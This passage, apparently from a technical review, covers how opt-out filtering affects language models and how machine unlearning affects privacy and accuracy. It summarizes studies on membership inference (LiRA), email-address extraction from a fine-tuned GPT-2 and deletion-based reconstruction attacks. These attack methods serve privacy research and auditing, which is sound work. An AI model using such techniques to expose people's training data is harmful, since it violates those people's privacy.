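News may have mattered so little because other sites quote and republish a newspaper's articles, so deleting its website leaves copies in the training data. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words with The New York Times and found them three-quarters as common after filtering as before. As in the two-copy regression, the remaining copies mask the effect of the deletion.

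A fact that appears on only one or two sites can be lost when those sites are removed from the training data. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in New York Times articles. The full model answered 28.9% correctly and the filtered model 27.5%. Both did barely better than guessing, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Some tests can't detect this kind of loss. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised set of questions about obscure facts, removed questions whose source websites had opted out of AI training, because the answers might appear on very few other sites. This cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855. A developer who used this test to measure what a model loses from opt-outs would miss the facts most at risk.

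### Opt-outs across languages

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule at full scale when they trained *Apertus*, a pair of open language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text. If a site had opted out, they deleted its text from every crawl back to 2013.

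Removing sites that blocked crawlers in robots.txt eliminated about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. Most of the non-English losses were in European languages that have plenty of text. The rule removed a site entirely even if it had blocked only one company's crawler, but kept sites whose robots.txt could not be found.

Apertus performs well for a fully open model even though its team complied with opt-outs, so complying doesn't prevent a developer from building a capable model. But the team didn't train a version on the unfiltered data, and it also filtered out toxic text, so we can't tell from the models' scores how much the opt-outs alone reduced performance.

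### Norwegian books and newspapers

Publishers can own a much larger share of the available text in a small language than in a widely spoken one. In 2023, Norwegian rights holders asked their government for compensation, and the government commissioned the National Library to find out how much their works contribute to language models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

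The researchers built a base corpus of 40 billion words from web pages, code, public documents and older books and newspapers. They built an extended corpus by adding books and newspapers that publishers control, which brought the total to 82 billion words. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for 64,000 steps, or about three passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one.

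The extended model, which was trained with the publishers' works, had a total score across nine skills 6.7% higher than the model trained without them. Its lead was largest in command of Norwegian (47.6 against 38.3), summarization (41.0 against 32.5) and judging whether reviews were positive (77.1 against 69.5). The model trained without the works did slightly better on translation (41.6 against 40.2) and on fairness and truthfulness (53.5 against 51.0).

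Not all of the gain is due to the publishers' works. To keep the balance between languages, the researchers also added about 15 billion words from other sources, mostly web pages and code, which is more than a third of the difference between the two corpora. They matched the length of training but not the size or variety of the data. A third model, trained with 42 billion extra words of ordinary text, would have shown how much the publishers' works contributed.

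To compare types of work, the researchers trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on nine selections of the publishers' texts. The table shows four of them.

| Skill | Base | Newspapers | Non-fiction | Fiction | Translated books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews | 69.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 34.5 |
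| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 43.3 |
| Command of Norwegian | 38.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 43.6 |
| Summarization | 32.5 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.4 | 27.5 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.2 |
| Total | 414.0 | 440.4 | 427.4 | 408.2 | 409.5 |

Newspapers helped most with command of Norwegian, which the researchers tested partly through comma placement and grammar correction, both of which newspaper editors check. Fiction made the model's writing more varied but lowered its total score by 1.4%, and translated books lowered it by 1.1%.

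The experiment does not show that novels harm a language model. Reading comprehension and summarization scores fell after extra training on any of the nine selections, even though both had improved in the model trained on the extended corpus from the start. Ending training on a narrow range of text probably made the models forget some of what they had learned. The researchers report no control model that spent the extra 10,000 steps on the base corpus. Fiction and translated books were also the smallest selections, so their texts were repeated most, with each novel appearing about 1.7 times as often as each newspaper article.

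Two pairs of models come closer to testing the removal of fiction. The model given all the publishers' books and newspapers scored a total of 435.6, and the one given everything except the fiction scored 441.0. Without the newspapers, leaving out the fiction made almost no difference (427.4 against 427.3). Fiction therefore seems unnecessary for these tests, but none of them involves writing or understanding a story, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for tests that do.

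The benefit of the publishers' works nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The extended corpus raised the total by only 0.6%. Mistral may already have learned enough that more data mattered little, or its training data, which its developer has not disclosed, may have included similar works. In the second case, a developer who filtered only the new data would still be relying on copyrighted text.

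After seeing the project's results, some rights holders objected to the use of newspapers that the researchers had believed they could redistribute. The team removed about a billion words, 2.5% of the base corpus, and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones.

### Training only on openly licensed text

The Common Pile is eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile model did best on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, but significantly worse than models trained on unlicensed web text on three tests of common sense: HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus lacks relevant text, and they cite evidence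 that HellaSwag scores depend on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. A model trained only on public domain and openly licensed text may therefore do well on science questions but worse on questions about everyday life.

The pattern held for Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of this text. It beat models with similar training budgets on more than half of the tests, especially in coding, but trailed on HellaSwag and PIQA. A version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Meta's Llama 2, even though its training data repeated some sources up to 16 times. The models in these comparisons dated from 2023 and 2024. The newer Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests, and there is not nearly enough openly licensed text to train on that many tokens without extreme repetition.

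These comparisons show how well a carefully chosen substitute can work, but not what the excluded works would have added, because the Common Pile is a different collection and not a filtered version of its rivals. Modern books are an obvious gap, since most public-domain US books were published before 1929. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models adapted for long texts predicted those texts less well when their training data lacked Books3, and suggests that professional writing is better structured and less noisy than other sources.

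Smaller projects face the same problem of quantity. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), fine-tuning on only the permissively licensed research articles lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.1). But that restriction left 1,431 of 2,657 articles, and a random cut of the same size might have lowered accuracy as much.

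Developers can also pay to license works they would otherwise have to delete. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes how the developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, combined openly licensed text with works licensed from their owners.

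## Does deleting one person's data expose someone else's?

Retraining a model without one person's records can make other people's records easier to detect. Research on unlearning has mostly checked whether the deleted records are gone, not how deletion affects other people. Paying to keep the data may satisfy a publisher, but people who use their legal right to have personal data erased usually want it gone.

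Researchers measure this exposure with two kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and guesses from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. A correct guess can be harmful by itself, for example by revealing a patient's diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV. In extraction, the attacker prompts a model until it reproduces training data, such as a phone number, that the attacker may never have seen.

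### The privacy onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested whether removing the most exposed examples makes the rest safe. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training pictures. Nobody needs to hide whether a picture is in CIFAR-10, so they used their attack only to measure exposure.

The attack, called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), trains many models, each on a random half of the pictures. For each picture, it records every model's confidence, measured as the gap between the model's two highest class scores. It fits one bell curve to the confidence values from models that trained on the picture and another to those from models that didn't. To guess whether a new model trained on the picture, it checks which curve better matches that model's confidence. A picture's privacy score is the share of models for which the guess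 is right, so 50% is no better than chance. The scores are averaged over 200,000 small models.

They then removed the 5,000 pictures with the highest scores. Most were atypical or mislabelled, so a model could only get them right by memorizing them. Finally, they trained new models on the other 45,000 and repeated the attack.

With its threshold set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 pictures from outside the training data, the attack identified 1.5% of the training pictures in the full CIFAR-10. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 safer pictures, so removing the others should have improved privacy 15-fold. After the removal and retraining, the attack identified 0.6% of them, an improvement of about 2.5 times, which the paper rounds to two. On CIFAR-100, the improvement was also smaller than the expected fivefold.

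Exposure rose sixfold for the pictures that stayed in CIFAR-10. In a model trained on half of them, the attack would identify about 135 pictures instead of 22, with about two false alarms. The researchers trained every model from scratch, so an unlearning procedure can't have caused the increase.

### Why other pictures became exposed

Carlini and colleagues tested four other explanations on CIFAR-10 and rejected them all:

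- Noise might have scrambled the ranking of pictures. But two separate sets of 100,000 models gave scores with a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures were the same in both.
- Models might leak more when they have less training data. But removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- A model might have limited room for memorizing, which the removal freed up for other pictures. But adding 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, which would fill that room again, did not make the remaining pictures safe.
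- Duplicate pictures might have distorted the scores. But the effect persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 duplicates.

An alternative explanation is that a picture becomes an outlier when more extreme pictures near it are removed. To test this, researchers chose target pictures and estimated how much removing each of the other pictures would help an attack on each target. They then removed the 25 pictures whose removal they estimated would help most. The table shows the attack's average advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing.

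| Target pictures | Pictures removed | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most affected by the onion effect | All 5,000 most exposed | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| The same ten | 25 per target | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Ten random pictures | 25 per target | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Ten of the safest pictures | 25 per target | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the ten most affected pictures, removing 25 neighbours raised exposure more than half as much as removing all 5,000. Their protection came mostly from a few similar pictures, which explains why unrelated ones from CIFAR-100 could not replace it. Most pictures get less protection from others, as the small rise in exposure for random targets shows.

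The mechanism resembles masking in regression, where deleting one of two copies raised the other's leverage. The effect was strongest for duplicates, where removing one or two copies of a picture raised the attack's advantage by 0.42 on average. But keeping duplicates is not a good way to protect people. The attack tests whether one particular copy was in the data, and that copy's presence barely affects the model if another copy remains. An attacker who wants to know whether the picture was there at all has an easier task with two copies than with one.

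Carlini and colleagues also describe how an attacker could abuse erasure rights by requesting the deletion of the records that hide a particular person. The attacker would need to control those records and know which ones matter. Finding such records in this experiment took thousands of models.

### Email addresses in a language model

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, looked for a similar effect in language models by trying to extract email addresses from them. They took WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and inserted real email addresses from the archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company, with each address appearing exactly once. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL on this text and prompted it with 25,000 short snippets from the web. They counted an address as extracted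 if it appeared in any of the model's answers.

The researchers then deleted all the extracted addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on what remained, and repeated the same prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the first had not. They kept deleting and fine-tuning until no new addresses appeared, after the fourth deletion.

Each deletion exposed few new addresses. The paper reports the results as percentages of the addresses, all below about 0.1%. In a related experiment that also used greedy decoding (always choosing the likeliest next token), a model trained on all the addresses revealed only 24, so each deletion probably exposed a couple of dozen new ones at most. These addresses were already unusually predictable for the original model, so they were probably close to extractable before the deletion.

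Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas random removal had almost no effect in the image experiment. The result suggests that some of the change is turnover in which addresses the model memorizes. To check for this, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full data as controls. The models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than the controls in every comparison.

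However, the controls kept the same starting weights and data order, so they differed only through tiny variations in how graphics chips calculate. Deleting addresses changes the training text itself, and probably shifts the text in later blocks too, because the researchers joined the passages before cutting them into blocks of 128 tokens. Deleting an equal amount of harmless text would have been a better control.

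### Does adding addresses protect the others?

Adding addresses to the training data can expose other people, just as deleting them can. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%. This time they sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which reveals far more addresses than greedy decoding. The model trained on half the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Of the addresses in the first 10%, the model trained on those alone revealed five, while the model trained on all the addresses revealed 39.

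Deletion is unlikely to generally increase the number of people exposed. The model trained on 90% of the addresses revealed 216 of them, while the model trained on all the addresses revealed 251 of that same 90%. Leaving out a tenth of the addresses therefore reduced the total exposure of the rest, though some individuals may have become newly exposed. The lower total doesn't help those individuals, but it matters to a developer deciding whether deletions do more harm than good.

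A separate experiment shows how new text can expose an older address. The researchers saved copies of a model during training and found addresses that it could not reproduce soon after seeing them but could reproduce later. They call this assisted memorization. Later text often contained similar names, so training on messages from one John might help the model complete another John's address.

The researchers found 177 such addresses. For each, they went back to the last saved model that did not reveal it, removed later text that contained names from the address, and repeated that stage of training. After this, 167 of the addresses could no longer be extracted.

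Overlapping names probably don't explain all of that drop, because assisted memorization is fragile anyway. In another test, the researchers replaced the later text with fresh text, without looking for overlaps, seven times for each of four addresses. The address became extractable in only about 36% of trials. So any large change to the text might have stopped nearly two-thirds of the addresses from being extractable, compared with the 94% that stopped being extractable when the overlapping text was removed. The comparison is rough because the test covered only four addresses, but it still suggests that shared names matter.

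Here, deleting text about one person protects another with a similar name, whereas in the image experiment, deleting similar examples removed protection. The results may differ because the attacks measure different things. Similar records can make it harder to tell whether a particular record was in the data, but they can also teach the model a pattern, such as a common first name, that helps it reproduce that record.

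### How far the email results reach

Fine-tuning on inserted email addresses lets researchers control exactly what the model is trained on, but models are not usually exposed to personal data this way. Borkar and colleagues put the addresses into unrelated Wikipedia passages, whereas real personal data usually appear next to facts about the person. Many of the addresses also share a domain and a naming pattern, so they are more alike than medical records or home addresses would be.

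The dataset was tiny, and the models in the main experiments trained on it for up to three passes. By contrast, a large model's pretraining corpus holds trillions of tokens, and developers try to remove duplicates and personal data from it. Borkar and colleagues also found assisted memorization in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, but they report the deletion result only for GPT-2 XL. Their prompts were random, so an attacker who knows something about the target might extract addresses these tests missed.

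### Comparing the models before and after

An attacker who saved the old model's answers can compare them with the new model's. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that querying both models reveals more about retained records than querying either alone. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) built a similar attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. Their attack was up to 22.7% more accurate on retained records than the best attack on a single model.

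Fu and colleagues also report that retraining alone made retained records easier to recognise. On CIFAR-10, an older attack correctly labelled 80.3% of retained pictures as training data before deletion and 90.9% afterwards. On three other datasets, the rise was 7 to 11 percentage points. These figures don't count false alarms, so an attack that labelled every picture as training data would score 100%. They are therefore weaker evidence than Carlini and colleagues' results, which held the false-alarm rate fixed.

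Comparing published statistics from before and after a deletion can expose someone else's data, even without machine learning. Suppose a service publishes the median age of five people aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, which is 40. The 60-year-old then has their data deleted, leaving two middle ages, 30 and 40. If the service publishes the lower one as the new median, it reveals another person's exact age.

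Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) give this kind of example in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. They acknowledge that a median reveals somebody's value even without deletions, so they also prove a stronger result for an artificial counting task. Without deletions, an algorithm can do the task accurately while protecting everyone's data. But if the service updates its answer after each deletion to match what retraining would produce, an attacker who controls a tiny share of the records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time.

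A simpler version of the attack, which needs many more records, shows how this works. The service counts how many times each ID number occurs in its data and publishes how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. For every ID number, the attacker owns a number of records that is divisible by 3. The attacker then deletes two records for one ID number, so their remaining records for it leave a remainder of 1. If a real person with that number is in the data, their record makes the remainder 2 and the published total rises by one. Otherwise the total stays the same. Adding noise to each answer makes this harder, but the attacker can combine answers about many groups of ID numbers.

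The proof shows that imitating retraining can't guarantee privacy for the people whose data remains, though ordinary classifiers may leak far less than this.

### Differential privacy as a bound

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model. Training algorithm A is differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set R of possible models,

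**Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ.**

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise during training. A smaller value of the privacy parameter, ε, gives stronger protection. The formal standard for approximate unlearning has the same form as the definition of differential privacy, but it compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data.

The definition also limits membership inference. The share of training records that an attack identifies can be at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 2, a negligible δ and the false-alarm rate of 0.01% that Carlini and colleagues used, no attack can identify a record more than 0.074% of the time. With ε = 6, the limit is 4%, which is higher than the 1.5% average that LiRA achieved on models with no protection. (The limit applies to every record, though, and LiRA did far better than its average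 on the most exposed ones.)

The guarantee holds for every dataset, including whatever remains after a deletion. If a developer retrains with the same guarantee, the onion effect can make a record more exposed, but not beyond the bound. However, an attacker with both models can combine information from them. If each model has ε = 2, the combined guarantee is only ε = 4, which raises the limit in the example from 0.074% to about 0.55%. Cohen and colleagues point out that a single guarantee covering every version would stop their attack, but would make the answers much less accurate for some tasks.

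Differential privacy reduces accuracy in ordinary training too, because it limits memorization, which models may need for rare kinds of example. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren et al., 2026) notes that developers of large models often choose a looser limit because a strict one makes predictions too imprecise. It also stresses that a guarantee may cover a single record or all of a person's data. If the guarantee covers one document and a person's address appears in 50 documents, that person has much weaker protection than ε suggests.

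### Unlearning can break the guarantee

Anything computed from a differentially private model alone keeps the model's privacy guarantee. But many approximate unlearning methods use the training data again, and if they don't add enough noise, the original guarantee no longer covers the result. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that many approximate methods made the remaining data easier to attack, even in models that had no such guarantee.

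In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) tested three approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers trained with differential privacy (ε = 2 or ε = 6) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked 500 models and calculated the ratio of correct identifications to false alarms for each picture. All the deleted pictures became safer, but every method raised the ratio for some retained pictures above the researchers' limit. More retained pictures exceeded the limit when the method deleted the most exposed pictures than when it deleted the least exposed, as the onion effect would predict.

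The number of real violations is uncertain because Gu and colleagues state their limit in two ways. Under the theorem they rely on, the logarithm of the ratio can't exceed ε, so with ε = 2 the ratio may reach 7.4. Their formal criterion compares the ratio directly with ε, so a ratio of 3 would count as a violation.

High ratios could also arise by chance. Each picture was in the training data of about 250 models and absent from about 250, and the researchers used the threshold that gave the highest ratio. Three correct identifications and one false alarm would give a ratio of 3, which could easily be luck. The increase after deleting exposed pictures is harder to explain by chance, but a count of violations would need a margin for error.

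### Auditing again after a deletion

A privacy audit applies only to the dataset and model tested. Brännvall and colleagues therefore argue that a retrained model is a new release that needs its own assessment. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 count data as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every individual. An average risk can't show that data meets this standard, especially when a deletion exposes only a few people.

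Repeating a weak test would achieve little. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If it flags one or two of 1,000 training records, those flags could be due to chance, so the test might miss a leak that affects several people. The researchers want auditors to check their tests on cases where they know what leaked, and to report results for the most vulnerable records.

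In a repeat audit, testing a retained record properly means comparing models trained with and without it, which is impossible if the organisation has already deleted the training set. Training enough comparison models is practical for models of tiny images but not for large language models, so language-model audits often test whether prompts can extract training data instead. Borkar and colleagues' results suggest keeping the old prompts and adding new ones for records that were nearly extractable before the deletion.

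If the company published the old model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies people already have. After retraining, an attacker can compare the old model with the new one.

### Deleting related records together

When a person asks for erasure, it makes sense to delete all copies of their data at once. Deleting only one copy leaves the person's data in the model, and the onion experiments show that the remaining copy can become easier to detect.

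Deleting other people's similar records is harder to justify. It would remove data that nobody asked to have erased, and it might expose still other records. Carlini and colleagues removed pictures in 50 rounds, each time deleting the 100 that were then most exposed. The remaining pictures were about as exposed as after a single removal of 5,000. In the email experiment, repeated deletion eventually stopped new addresses from appearing, but only for one fixed set of prompts. Removing text with overlapping names might prevent some extraction, but for a common first name it could mean deleting text about thousands of people.

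## What further damage does approximate unlearning do?

Any difference between an approximately unlearned model and one retrained without the deleted data is an error of the unlearning procedure. This error is often largest on inputs that resemble those data.

### Gradient ascent, random relabelling and RMU

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves them along the gradient, using the forget set:

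θ_new = θ + η∇ℓ(θ; x_f, y_f),

where η is the learning rate and (x_f, y_f) is a deleted example. The procedure has no natural end, so developers stop it after a set number of steps or add a term that preserves performance on retained data.

Random relabelling trains the model in the usual direction but gives every deleted example a fresh random label at each step. With two classes, the labels average out to 50–50, so the model gradually becomes unsure about the deleted examples. If the developer trains only on these examples and adds a small penalty on large weights, the model eventually becomes unsure about every input.

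RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a language model's internal activations. The developer picks one layer and random target directions for its activations. Training on the forget set pushes the activations towards those targets, while training on retained text holds them near their original values. This training changes only some of the weights in that layer and the two before it. When a prompt resembles the forget set, the later layers receive scrambled input and can't produce a sensible answer.

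### How gradient ascent reaches other inputs

In the earlier regression with ten examples at (1, 1) and a flagged one at (10, 20), retraining without the flagged example lowers the slope from 1.909 to 1. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.001 lowers it to 1.03 after 13 steps. After seven more steps, the slope is −1.49, so the model predicts −1.49 for the ten retained examples, whose outcome is 1.

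With more features, gradient ascent can also move the weights in the wrong direction. Each step moves them along x_f, so the prediction at another input x_q changes in proportion to the inner product x_q′x_f. In the exact deletion formula, the corresponding factor is x_q′(X′X)⁻¹x_f, which is small in directions where the data are plentiful. Gradient ascent on the forget set alone omits the (X′X)⁻¹ term because it ignores the retained data.

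Dolgova and Stich calculated the resulting error. After T steps, the expected squared error at a retained input x_q exceeds the retrained model's by about

**(x_q′x_f)² · c · σ², where c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²,**

σ² is the noise variance and ‖x_f‖ is the length of x_f. The terms left out shrink as the dataset grows.

Suppose all inputs have length 1, so the inner product is the cosine similarity. Consider two queries whose similarities to the deleted example are 0.9 and 0.3. With η = 0.05, c is 2.54 after ten steps. The extra error is 0.81 × 2.54 = 2.06 times the noise variance at the first query and 0.09 × 2.54 = 0.23 times at the second, a ninefold difference. After 20 steps both errors are about 13 times as large, and the ratio between them is the same. In a large dataset, retraining without one such example would hardly change either prediction.

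The effects of random relabelling spread in a similar way. Dolgova and Stich analysed them in a logistic regression with more features than examples, which can fit every training example exactly. Retraining such a model without the deleted example leaves its predictions for retained examples unchanged, so any change that relabelling causes in those predictions is procedural error. Suppose relabelling lowers the deleted example's logit (the logarithm of the odds) from 4 to 0. Ignoring the weight penalty, a retained example's logit falls by 4 times its similarity to the deleted example. If the model gave the retained example's correct class a probability of 98%, that probability falls to 60% at a similarity of 0.9 and to 94% at 0.3.

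### Why fine-tuning on retained data leaves a gap

One repair is to train on the retained data during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich proved that, in the same setting, this restores the model's predictions on the retained examples. If the developer includes all of those examples and makes the weight penalty vanishingly small, the average predictions for them end up matching the retrained model's, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new inputs.

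Suppose a model has two features. The retained example is (1, 0), with a logit of 4, and the deleted example is (0.8, 0.6). A model retrained on the retained example alone has weights (4, 0). It gives the deleted example a logit of 3.2, or a probability of 96%, because the two examples are similar. Training on random labels for the deleted example pushes that logit to 0, or a probability of 50%. Only the weights (4, −5.33) give the deleted example a logit of 0 and keep the retained example's logit at 4.

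The unlearned model still gives the retained example 98%. But for a new input at (0.6, 0.8), close to the deleted example, the retrained model gives 92% and the unlearned model gives 13%. The retained example fixes only the first weight, so the random label determines the second.

Unlearning with random labels can cause errors because it trains the model to be unsure about examples that a retrained model might classify correctly. An audit that tested only retained training examples would miss these errors, so it also needs to test new inputs near the forget set.

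### Digits and couches

In Dolgova and Stich's experiment on handwritten digits, the damage was greatest for the digits most like the deleted nines. This happened with both gradient ascent and random relabelling, used without any training on retained data.

In a harder test, only half of the couch pictures were deleted from CIFAR-100, so the model still had to recognise couches. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The influence-based method shifts the model's weights by an amount estimated with influence functions.

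| Model | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Influence-based | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Random relabelling | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuning on retained pictures | 79.0 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 67.6 |

The influence-based model's overall accuracy was within 0.6 points of the retrained model's, but its accuracy on new couches was 17.6 points lower. Couches are one of 100 classes, so this loss lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

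Gradient ascent left the model about equally accurate on deleted and retained couches, whereas the retrained model's accuracy on the two groups differed by 52 points. Gradient ascent had made the model less accurate on couches in general without removing most of what it had memorized about the deleted ones.

Random relabelling matched retraining on new pictures of couches but lost 4.2 points on new pictures overall, far more than the couch class alone can explain. Fine-tuning, which never uses the deleted pictures, lost 4.5 points. Much of the overall loss from relabelling therefore probably comes from the extra training rather than the false labels.

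The local damage was worse when the researchers deleted 90% of the couches. The influence-based model then recognised only 17.6% of the couches that stayed in the training data, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model. On the standard measures, which average over all classes, the influence-based method was still one of the two closest to retraining.

### Does entanglement cause the damage?

These results suggest that unlearning does the most harm where retained data share features with the forget set. Earlier studies tested this by changing the data or the unlearning algorithm, but either change could affect the outcome regardless of shared features. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept both fixed and changed the model.

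The researchers trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using the selective gradient masking that Shilov and colleagues developed to steer biology into a reserved part of the network. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They left the reserved part in place. To measure entanglement, they compared the final-layer activations for biology articles with those for other articles. More masking separated the two groups further, and the largest change was between 40% and 60%.

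They then unlearned biology from each model with three methods. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, and measured the damage as the rise in loss on retained articles.

- Weighted gradient ascent combines ascent on biology, concentrated on the words the model predicts most confidently, with ordinary training on retained articles. The cost in the least entangled models was about a quarter of the cost in the most entangled one.
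- With RMU the cost was also about a quarter, although RMU did so little damage to retained articles in any model that the absolute difference was tiny.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on retained articles while pushing the weights away from their original values. The most entangled model's cost was only about 1.3 times as high as that of the least entangled models, and the error ranges overlapped.

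Wybitul and colleagues measured this damage by comparing each model's loss before and after unlearning, without comparing it to a retrained model. This hardly matters for distant topics such as history, because Shilov and colleagues found that deleting the biology articles slightly improved similar models on those topics. A rise in loss there must therefore come mainly from the unlearning procedure. In medicine and chemistry, deletion itself does harm, so the measured damage combines the effects of deletion and the procedure. Unlearning damaged these neighbouring sciences more than distant topics. The less entangled models again did better with the first and third methods, but the results for RMU were unclear.

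The experiment is good evidence that the structure of the model matters, but besides changing entanglement, masking concentrates biology in a small part of the network, which could itself make biology easier to remove. The experiment also had only one model at each level of masking, and with RMU the 20% model did about as well as the least entangled ones, which doesn't fit the trend.

### How far the damage spreads

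Unlearning benchmarks usually test knowledge of the target topic and general knowledge, using an exam such as MMLU, but little in between. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) built *RippleBench* to cover that middle range, with questions on subjects progressively less related to dangerous biology. They extracted 584 topics, such as anthrax, from the WMDP-Bio test and retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each. A language model then listed facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961 questions.

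They measured distance by the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the articles and by an article's rank in the search results. For the influenza B virus, the first ten results include influenza A, ranks 50 to 100 include rhinovirus, and ranks 250 to 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Beyond rank 500, most articles are unrelated, such as one on a cyberattack against the British Library.

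Rank is a rough measure of how close an article is to a topic. The article ranked 400th for influenza may still be closely related, but for a subject with few articles, the 50th may already be off-topic. A search for Agent Orange, the herbicide, also returns articles about a punk band. Crowdworkers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one article was very close and the other distant, but only about half the time when both were distant.

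In tests of eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, accuracy fell sharply near the target in every version. It generally recovered with distance from the target, but some loss remained even beyond rank 50.

| Method | How it unlearns | Accuracy as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on retained text | Starts more than 25% below the original and stays well below it |
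| TAR | Trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge | Starts more than 25% below the original and stays well below it |
| ELM | Imitates a model that doesn't know the subject | Recovers smoothly |
| RMU | Scrambles activations on the forget set | Falls near the target, then partly recovers |
| RMU-LAT | Adds attacks on the model's activations to RMU training | Falls moderately, with less damage elsewhere |
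| RepNoise | Pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise | Falls near the target, then partly recovers |
| RR | Redirects activations towards unrelated directions | Falls moderately and returns nearly to the original |
| PB&J | Removes activation directions linked to the target | Falls moderately and returns nearly to the original |

The table doesn't show which method is most precise, because the methods that forgot more near the target also did more damage far away. A fairer comparison would stop each method at the same level of forgetting. Rinberg and colleagues compared eight stages of each unlearning run. RMU's accuracy fell steadily from stage to stage, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered, so the point at which a developer stops can change the result. ELM's loss followed almost the same curve in four model families, which suggests that the curve's shape depends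 mainly on the method.

The models also did much better on questions about closely related topics than on the original WMDP-Bio questions. Unlearning had therefore suppressed the tested facts without removing much of the related knowledge, while also damaging knowledge of distant topics.

Another weakness is that the correct answer is B or C in 82% of the questions. A damaged model might default to one letter, and it would score 44% by always choosing C but only 8% by always choosing D. This could distort comparisons between models, although Rinberg and colleagues argue that it can't because every model answers the same questions. Shuffling the answer options would remove the problem.

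RippleBench compares unlearned models only with the original model. A model retrained without dangerous biology would also lose some accuracy on viruses, so the unlearning procedure probably doesn't cause all of the drop on closely related topics. In filtering experiments, models lost little or no performance in unrelated subjects, so the procedure is the more likely cause of the drop on distant topics.

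### Well-connected facts

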